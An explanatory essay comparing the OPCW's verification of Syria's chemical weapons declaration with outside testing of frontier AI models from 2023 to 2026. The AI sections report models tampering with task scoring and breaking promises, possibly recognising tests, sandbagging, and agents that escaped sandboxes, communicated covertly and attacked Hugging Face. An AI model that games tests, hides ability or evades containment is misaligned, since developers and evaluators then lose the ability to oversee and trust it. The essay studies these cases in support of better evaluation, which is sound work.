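On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the eastern edge of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from more than 1,000 to about 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, Syria agreed to hand over its chemical weapons to avert the strikes, according to an AFP report in the Hindustan Times.

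Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. Two weeks later, the OPCW's executive council and the UN Security Council required it to declare its entire chemical weapons programme and let the OPCW verify the programme's destruction. Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). The chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed all of them under OPCW supervision. The OPCW also confirmed the destruction of the 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

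This was real disarmament, carried out during a war. But it was weak evidence of Assad's intentions, because a government threatened with air strikes would probably have signed whether or not it meant to hide part of its arsenal.

### Why a large surrender could protect a small reserve

Assad could hardly have declared no chemical weapons just after a sarin attack on that scale. Iraq had submitted an empty nuclear declaration in 1991 and abandoned it within three months. A large declaration is easier to believe than an empty one, and it makes a small omission hard to notice because outsiders rarely know the exact size of a secret arsenal.

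Suppose foreign intelligence services estimate that a government has between 1,100 and 1,500 tonnes of chemical weapons (the numbers here are invented). If it declares 400 tonnes, they know it is lying. But if it has 1,350 tonnes and declares 1,300, the declaration falls within their range. The missing 50 tonnes are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so comparing totals cannot reveal them.

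A small reserve can still do a lot of harm. The February issue of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder beside the ventilation openings of a cave system. The gas injured 35 people they could name and affected dozens more. A government that uses gas this way needs few munitions, and hundreds of tonnes would matter mainly in a war against another state.

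Outsiders could not tell from the surrender of the larger stock whether Syria was sincere, though they might reasonably have taken the sacrifice as a sign that it was. In the signalling model, the surrendered weapons are part of c, the direct cost of accepting inspection. A government that hands over 1,300 of its 1,350 tonnes gives up slightly less than one that hands over everything, so the surrender is no harder for a cheat than for an honest government.

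In September 2013, Assad risked being bombed if he refused to give up his chemical weapons. Surrendering the declared stockpile also weakened that threat, because foreign governments then had much less reason to go to war over omissions from his declaration.

### How the OPCW tested the declaration

From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team took samples, compared Syria's records with its declaration and questioned officials. Al-bab's late-2020 survey, *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons*, shows how the official account lost credibility.

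Syria at first declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after consultations with the OPCW. Almost three years into the process, it still had not adequately explained four agents in the inspectors' samples.

Two underground sites caused particular trouble. Al-bab's account of them comes from the journalist Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential report by the assessment team. At Hafir 1, on the outskirts of Damascus, inspectors found sarin in equipment for mixing it and pouring it into ballistic missiles. They also found traces of ingredients for VX, another nerve agent, which Syria had not initially acknowledged using there.

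The other site was al-Sayed, west of Homs. Syria said it had planned to fill munitions with sarin there but had never completed the project. Soil samples nevertheless contained sarin's main ingredients. Officials suggested that second-hand equipment from other facilities or the tyres of passing trucks had carried the contamination there. When this did not convince the inspectors, officials described a top-secret experiment from ten years earlier, an attempt to combine sarin and VX in one warhead that they said had ended in a large spill. They could not produce any original documents about it.

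The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible. Contamination does spread in a war, and one odd result could have had an innocent cause. The order of the explanations is more suspicious, because officials who knew the site's history could have mentioned a large nerve agent spill at the start but did so only after their other suggestions had failed.

The records also showed that Syria had made more of some chemicals than it had declared. According to al-bab, Syria at one point explained the discrepancy by saying it had used 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard and 15 tonnes of nerve agent for research, which normally requires tiny amounts. Those 85 tonnes equal about 6.5% of the declared total. The discrepancy was large enough that Syria could have kept a substantial reserve, although it could also have fired, lost or dumped some or all of the 85 tonnes.

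Syria also said it had used or destroyed at least 2,000 chemical shells after converting them to conventional weapons. The inspectors doubted this because the conversion would hardly have been worth the expense. Syria had agreed to keep the remains of destroyed munitions and production equipment for further study, but inspectors found that the remains had disappeared. A military official later told the inspectors he had sent the remains to a smelting company.

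Syria repeatedly amended its declaration in response to what inspectors discovered, much as Iraq had done in the early 1990s. The OPCW called the unresolved questions "outstanding issues". By 2026 it had raised 26 and resolved 7, leaving 19 open, the same number as in late 2020. The count is a poor measure of what was missing, because one issue might concern a discrepancy in the records and another an entire nerve agent plant.

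Shortly after Assad's fall, the OPCW's director-general summarised the remaining concerns in a statement (OPCW, 2024). Syria might never have declared significant amounts of chemical weapons, which put the completeness of its declaration in doubt. Inspectors also could not verify the fate of some weapons that Syria had declared. This affected the declaration's correctness, because Syria's account of what had happened to those weapons rested largely on its own word.

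### Attacks, a deadline and a suspension

Meanwhile, investigators found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. In 2018 OPCW members created the Investigation and Identification Team to name those responsible for attacks. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Lataminah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit the town's hospital.

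The sarin attacks were strong evidence against the declaration. All the declared chemicals had left Syria in 2014, so if its air force dropped sarin in 2017, the government had either kept some back or made more. The chlorine attacks were weaker evidence because chlorine has many industrial uses. The treaty bans it only when someone intends it as a weapon, so a government could legally hold large amounts without declaring them.

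According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), the United States carried out air strikes in response to a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018.

On 9 July 2020, the OPCW's executive council responded to the Lataminah findings by giving Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the three attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue. As Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the council reasoned that the attacks showed that the earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole programme. Syria completed none of the three measures.

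In April 2021 the member states voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. The Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper reported 87 votes in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. Syria could no longer vote, join the executive council or hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by the treaty. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, no member had received such a penalty before.

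### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles, saying it wanted to keep them from extremists. The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to cooperate with the OPCW, and inspection teams began travelling to Syria in March 2025.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress* report for May 2026, the organisation had information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By then its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former weapons experts. They had concluded that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of the locations they visited.

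Inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried at one site. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product in samples from August 2025, then a second agent in samples from January 2026. The OPCW did not name either agent. In October 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentioned evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. This was probably the same discovery.

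In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW about storage containers for chemical ingredients and 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors and the Syrian authorities spent months planning a visit near Aleppo, partly because the area was dangerous. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, more than a dozen containers had been emptied and the cylinders were gone. Officials said workers had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where inspectors saw fragments that might have come from them. The army opened an investigation.

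Under Assad, inspectors would probably have treated this loss of evidence as concealment, as they had when the munition remains went to the smelter. The new government had much less to gain by hiding its predecessor's weapons, and it was admitting inspectors to other undeclared sites. Theft, carelessness or local officials acting on their own seem more likely explanations, but the OPCW was still waiting for the investigation's findings in May.

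War in the region forced the inspectors to leave in March. They returned after security improved, and in May they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in the northern coastal and central areas. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. This weakens the old government's claim that rebels carried out that attack, although owning rockets of the same type does not prove who fired the ones at Ghouta.

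Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. In October, Arab News quoted the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, as saying that the amendment added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed.

On 9 July the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure demanded in 2020 first, and 19 issues were still open at the end of June. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), however, the member states had allowed the council to take progress into account. This exception applied only to Syria and did not change its obligations. The council's decision rewarded Syria for cooperating before it had accounted for everything, and Iraq's leaders had complained that they never received such a reward.

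In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs found in May. These were the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria they had confirmed since 2014. In October Al-Shaibani said Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents. A month later another minister said it was more than 100,000 pages, according to the state news agency SANA. The second version seems more likely, because Syria's UN ambassador had cited 60,000 pages in June.

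The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced a further find on 24 November. She said inspectors had identified equipment early that month that they believed was for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

The work may soon stop for lack of money. Dallafior told staff that the OPCW would pause its operations in December, including deployments to Syria, while it revised its plans for 2027. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that the organisation lacked a quarter of its annual budget. Gregory Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. Abdulghany puts the extra cost of the Syrian work in 2027 at about €12.3 million. A Syrian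 delegation in The Hague that week asked for a joint roadmap and timetable to finish the inspections and the destruction.

### What the finds prove

Inspectors have now proved that Assad's declaration was incomplete. OPCW teams saw the munitions and verified the destruction of 42 bombs, so the evidence doesn't rest on the word of the new government alone, which has a motive to blame its predecessor and please the OPCW. Years before Assad fell, the teams had also concluded from samples and records that the declaration was unreliable. At the Security Council, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame for the new finds.

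How much chemical agent Syria kept is still unknown. On the day it restored Syria's rights, the executive council approved a plan to verify the destruction of "Category 3" weapons at Al-Qutayfah, where Syria has a storage facility. The treaty uses that category mainly for unfilled munitions, which count as chemical weapons if they were designed to carry chemical agent. If the plan covered the 42 bombs, as the timing suggests, they were probably empty. They would then prove that Syria hid munitions, but the evidence that it hid chemical agent would come from the buried barrels and the sarin attacks. The OPCW also found chemicals separately from the bombs and rockets, and was still analysing them in May.

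The OPCW said that more than 100 locations may have been involved in chemical weapons activities, but inspectors had yet to visit most of them. Some could turn out to be offices, depots used only briefly, or places listed by mistake. In March, OPCW (2026) announced a complete inventory of the programme's sites, munitions and equipment, which should eventually replace this estimate.

It is also unclear when the government decided to cheat. Perhaps Assad ordered a reserve kept back in 2013, as Iraq's leaders did in 1991. Officers might instead have hidden weapons without telling him, or the government might have complied at first and rebuilt part of its arsenal during the war. The Ghouta-type rockets are consistent with an old reserve, but a factory could have kept making the same design. Rebuilding would not excuse the false declaration, because Syria had to report new weapons too. But it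 would weaken the argument that Syria surrendered so much in 2013 in order to protect a small reserve.

A written order could settle this, as the report from the Al Atheer weapons plant did for Iraq. The OPCW's reports for February and May mention no such order, but one may still turn up, because investigators had yet to translate and analyse many of the documents they had received.

### A decade without a clean verdict

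By the time Assad fell, the OPCW had issued about 135 monthly reports on Syria. Its inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed what it declared, but they rightly refused to say that it had declared everything. UNSCOM had been less cautious in Iraq before 1995 and had to revise its positive conclusions.

The inspectors' refusal to clear Syria did not by itself show that it still had weapons. Inspectors also declined to clear Iraq in 2003, and Iraq turned out to have no significant stocks. Both countries' official accounts had gaps that nobody could fill. The evidence against Syria was stronger because it included chemical attacks carried out years after the declared stock was gone, which investigators attributed to the Syrian air force. The case against Iraq relied much more on missing records and Iraq's past lies.

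The inspectors correctly reported that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but their reports did not get the weapons surrendered. Other governments had to decide how to respond, and they did little that would have changed Assad's mind. Syria lost some voting rights in the OPCW, whose findings Assad already rejected. The American air strikes of 2017 and 2018 were much more serious, but they punished the use of gas, so a government that quietly kept its weapons in storage had little reason to expect strikes. No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

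Confessing would also have been dangerous for Assad's government. To satisfy the council in 2020, Syria would have had to identify where it made and stored the weapons used at Lataminah, and so admit to the attacks. In return, it would have kept its voting rights. Iraq's leaders had faced a similar dilemma, but Assad's officials also risked incriminating themselves in attacks on civilians. The new government could open the same sites at far less risk because the evidence there incriminated the people it had overthrown. It now has 18 suspects in custody, including senior officers.

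The long investigation still had some value because it left other governments little excuse for treating Syria as fully disarmed and gave the teams that returned in 2025 a list of questions to pursue. The original bargain is harder to judge. It spared Assad the threatened air strikes and left him able to gas civilians for years afterwards, but it also removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war. No one can know how much of this he would otherwise have used.

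The OPCW may no longer be able to confirm that Syria's declaration is complete, even with a government that wants it to. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe Syria could ever produce a "100-percent accurate declaration". He said Israeli air strikes had complicated the search, and Al-Shaibani said Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records. Some of the open questions concern agents and shells that Assad's officials said they had used up or destroyed, and there may be no evidence left to check those claims against.

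## What AI developers let outside testers see, 2023–2025

Outsiders who tested advanced AI models in 2023–2025 mostly had only the developer's permission, whereas the OPCW had authority under a treaty when it questioned Syria's declaration. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access was at the developers' discretion and rarely began more than a few weeks before a model's launch.

Some testers worked for governments, mainly at the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart (US AISI, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Others worked for nonprofits such as METR, which assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. The testers looked for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for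 signs that a model might act against its users' wishes.

Developers could influence which version of a model testers received, what they could examine and how long they had to test it. States with secret weapons programmes used the same kinds of control to deceive inspectors. None of the AI examples proves that a developer had a hidden aim, and most have an ordinary explanation.

### From weapons sites to AI models

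Each main part of an arms inspection has a rough counterpart at an AI company.

| Arms control | AI company | What outsiders can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | System card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards | What the developer claims |
| Site | Checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one point in its training), or a model that staff already use inside the company | Only what is true of the versions they can reach |
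| Sample | Test run, in which the model attempts a set of tasks | How that version behaves on those tasks |
| Special inspection | Access to records and staff after an incident | Whatever the company agrees to show |

The distinction between correctness and completeness applies well to AI developers. A system card could describe a released model accurately but omit a more capable one that only the company's staff use. Testing the released model would help show that the card was correct, but it would reveal almost nothing about the other model.

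The comparison is also weaker because a model is a set of computer files, which can be copied. Iraq had one missile fewer each time it handed one over, but a company can give testers a copy of a model, or delete one, and keep as many others as it likes. Testers therefore cannot draw up a material balance. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so records of its use might show roughly how much training a company has done, but copying the finished model takes very little.

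A developer can also change a model after testing by training it further, adjusting the filters that block harmful requests, or connecting it to new software tools. Any of these changes might make an earlier result out of date. Unlike North Korea's plutonium, whose isotopes held evidence of how it was produced, a model's answers carry no comparable trace of how the company trained it or what other versions exist.

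Iraq, already under sanctions, risked war if it refused inspectors, but an AI developer that declined outside testing in these years risked mainly criticism and some loss of trust. In the signalling model, R, the loss from refusing, was therefore small, so developers could bargain over the terms of testing. L, the loss on discovery, is harder to estimate because developers had few binding rules about what to show a tester, whereas Iraq's hidden calutrons broke a treaty.

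Once a company releases an AI model, anybody with an account can test it, an advantage outsiders lacked with weapons. Independent researchers used similar access to expose a carmaker whose vehicles had passed the official tests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the company had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

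The software could detect a test because the official procedure was fixed and known in advance. A car in a laboratory runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to steer it. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

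The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to study the emissions of three European diesels: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers' road measurements did not match the laboratory results. The EPA's own spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had not revealed the problem.

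*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), reports that the researchers' findings led CARB and the EPA to investigate. When the two regulators demanded an explanation in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained the software. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September.

The cars would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind. The road measurements worked because they changed the conditions the software checked for and the researchers could get cars that Volkswagen had not chosen. The measurements showed only a discrepancy, and the regulators' investigation and the company's admission were needed to establish that it was deliberate.

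An AI model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed it to. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but that it may have recognised it was being tested. If so, the good results could have misled Anthropic as much as Apollo.

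### Which version the testers received

Testers often examined a different version of a model from the one the public later used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025), METR tested an earlier checkpoint of that model. METR also tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released two months later. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) adds that the company also gave its outside assessors the final launch candidates.

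The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Unlike the public model, the test version lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes changed their own software to work around the tool and formatting problems. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions.

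The faults with tools probably made o1 look less capable than it was, but the missing safeguards probably made the test more informative. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers cannot easily tell whether it could have carried it out, so they sometimes ask for a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Whether using a different checkpoint is a problem therefore depends on how it differs from the released model, and testers usually have to rely on the developer to tell them.

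Testers can sometimes check what developers tell them. OpenAI gave METR some of its internal results for GPT-4.5, and METR's quick experiments seemed consistent with them. This was some evidence that the results were correct, but OpenAI had chosen which ones to share.

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of chatbots run by LMArena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies enter many versions of their models privately and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They also warned that the version on the public ranking might differ from the one available to users, citing a post by LMArena and press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick, one of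 the new models.

Publishing only the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck, such as which visitors vote and which rival models appear. Suppose a company enters 27 identical versions, and luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level.

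Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies must have come from chance, but the second gap could also reflect a real preference among voters.

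The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper gives the gain in its simulation as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of its authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. Their affiliation does not affect the argument that picking the highest of several scores inflates the result.

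Meta may simply have been trying to decide which version to release. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often end up with several candidate models that are good at different tasks, and that there are valid reasons for private testing. LMArena's policy also allowed private testing.

Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but a developer could use the same method for a safety inspection by running the test privately on many checkpoints and giving outsiders the one with the least alarming result. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has done this. It would be harder if the testers chose the checkpoint.

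### What the testers could examine

For most outside testers, examining a model meant sending it requests and reading its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access and distinguish it from three other kinds:

- Grey-box access includes some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
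- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own.
- Outside-the-box access covers the records of how the company built and tested the model, including its data, code and internal results.

At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond black-box access and summary documents.

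Asking a model questions is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave dangerously whenever it reads a particular sequence of three words, each from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. With access to the model's weights, the tester could use mathematical methods to narrow the search, though these might also fail.

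Black-box testers also find it hard to distinguish a model's limits from the effects of the filters around it. If the system refuses a request for help with a weapon, the model may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have stopped a model that could have answered. The difference matters if a user later finds a way around the filter. Fine-tuning can help settle the question, because a little extra training may bring out knowledge that the model was trained not to reveal.

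Casper and colleagues also note that a developer who knows what the black-box tests contain can change how the model responds to them without correcting the underlying fault. This resembles the Volkswagen case, but it need not be deliberate deception, because engineers normally fix the failures they know about.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access can achieve. It argues that such access should be the minimum for any audit, because a model's answers are concrete evidence about that particular system. Testers can also repeat their questions as often as they like and need not understand how the model works. On this view, they can therefore be sure that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the testers and the public have the same version and the model behaves the same way when it is not being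 tested, which Volkswagen's cars did not do when they left the emissions laboratory.

The two papers are compatible because access can be necessary for a good audit but not sufficient. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which conducts such tests and would benefit from wider access. But the limits they describe follow from how the tests work and would apply to any auditor.

Access widened somewhat during these years. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent testers could read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before giving an answer, which can help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. OpenAI also once gave METR an attestation, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not verify this from the model's answers, but an attestation commits a developer to a specific claim that a document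 or a former employee might later prove false. The IAEA's Additional Protocol works partly in the same way.

Scope also includes the subjects that testers cover. For o3 and o4-mini, US AISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, the models' ability to act on their own, and an early version of the safeguards. METR also tested the models' ability to act on their own, Apollo looked for deception, and the security firm Pattern Labs set hacking challenges. Dividing the work makes sense because the testers have different skills, but they could all miss a problem that falls between their subjects. A long list of testers also does not show how thoroughly each one could test.

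Even with limited access, the testers found behaviour unflattering to OpenAI. METR detected o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. On a task to make a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it.

OpenAI published these findings in its own system card. This is limited evidence of openness, because a partial disclosure can make an account look complete, as Iraq and Syria showed. The card contains no sign that OpenAI published the findings for that purpose.

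METR also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs but cautioned that sandbagging might not be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. The same test might therefore be good at finding cheating that leaves a visible trace but poor at finding unused ability.

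### How long the testers had

METR had a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for 7 days and worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. UK AISI and Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and covered both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week by 2025. One current tester called the change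 "reckless".

These accounts all come from a single newspaper report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI's system cards support part of it, because they independently state how many days of access METR had. They also show that METR had about twice as long to test o3 and o4-mini as it had for GPT-4.5. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change if OpenAI had since built tests that it could reuse quickly.

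Testers need time because their first results are often wrong. To test whether a model can carry out a long task, they write software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. The two institutes first ran o1 on a small set of practice tasks, looked for failures caused by their software, and adjusted the software. They then ran the full tests, found remaining faults, returned to the practice tasks, and ran everything again.

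Stopping a test early usually makes a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, but a third of its otherwise successful attempts fail because of a formatting fault that testers could fix with another week's work. Without that week, the testers would measure 40%. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, the result would wrongly suggest that this model did not need them.

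METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but small improvements to METR's software were still raising their scores, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR therefore reported that it had not seen a dangerous level of ability, which is a much weaker finding than that the models lacked it.

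METR expressed similar doubts about its evaluation of o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said the evaluation was "conducted in a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and it expected higher scores with more effort. It also considered pre-release testing insufficient by itself to manage the risks.

The two institutes were just as cautious about o1. They wrote that clearer conclusions would require more time, more resources and observation of the model in real use, and that their results should not be taken as a sign that o1 was safe or suitable for release. But a reader who learns only that government experts tested a model before launch may assume they approved it.

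The timing of a test can matter as much as its length. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and for o3 and o4-mini both state that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety when they test a model after its training is complete, and suggest that testing during development may be important. A test in the last weeks before launch also leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems, and the company's own staff may already be using the model by then.

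### Why an honest developer might limit access

An honest developer could have made all of these choices. Companies often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so testers must either start early on a version that may differ from the final one or have only a few days with the final version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer describe what the company releases. A developer could avoid this by delaying the launch, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor.

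Security is a good reason to restrict deeper access. Even a model's next-word probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design. A tester with a version that never refuses requests could misuse it or leak a way past the safeguards. Testers who work for several companies might accidentally reveal one company's trade secrets to another.

Outside testing also takes money and staff time. Employees have to set up access, answer questions and supervise the work, and those who know how to do this securely may be needed elsewhere. In the signalling model, these burdens are part of c.

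Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably overcome most of these difficulties. A company could let testers run white-box methods on its own servers without copying the weights, or have them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as auditors do in other industries. Some of the newer technical methods still need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for the largest models.

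Honest developers have strong reasons to limit access, so the limits are weak evidence of a developer's intentions, just as Iraq's obstruction was weak evidence of whether it still had weapons.

A restriction would be more suspicious if the usual reasons did not explain it. Fear of theft explains why a developer would withhold a model's weights, but it does not explain well why one would end ordinary black-box access after a week, since customers will soon have much the same access. If the developer finished the model shortly before launch, that would explain the short test well. To check this, outsiders would need to know when the developer finished the model and what its staff did with it before launch. They could seldom learn this through black-box access, but an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff, might be able to.

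## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies, using internal systems and records that testers had rarely seen. The companies still chose the evaluators and set many of the terms. Those terms do not show that either company has a hidden aim.

Much of the evaluators' work also differs from the search for Iraq's calutrons because it examines whether AI models act against their developers' intentions, which the developers may not know themselves. A company and its evaluator can therefore both want to find out. But inspection terms that suit a joint search for a faulty model might work badly if the company wanted to hide the fault.

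### Why access widened

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate, and that hundreds eventually joined an attack that lasted several days. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

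Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by sending the model questions. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but both points hold regardless.

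In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and promised "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, as Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express).

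On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The one-page document listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not explain how the evaluations should work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

In the signalling model, these events raised R, the loss from refusing. A leading developer that refused evaluators in October would have stood out from its rivals and broken a public promise, much as a government without election observers came to look guilty. A leading developer's consent therefore revealed less about its motives than the terms it accepted did.

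### The Hugging Face investigation as an inspection

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. They expected to spend two days at the company, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

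The gaps may have been unintentional, since the incident had produced a great deal of material and OpenAI supplied more when the researchers asked. But under the original two-day plan, the researchers would have worked from a less complete record, and they could point out only the gaps they noticed. Inspectors in Iraq had the same difficulty, although there the government had deliberately selected the documents.

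The researchers had more transcripts than they could read, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. The detection probability p thus depended on the researchers' capacity for analysis as well as their access.

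OpenAI removed non-public information from the report that METR and Redwood published in August. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

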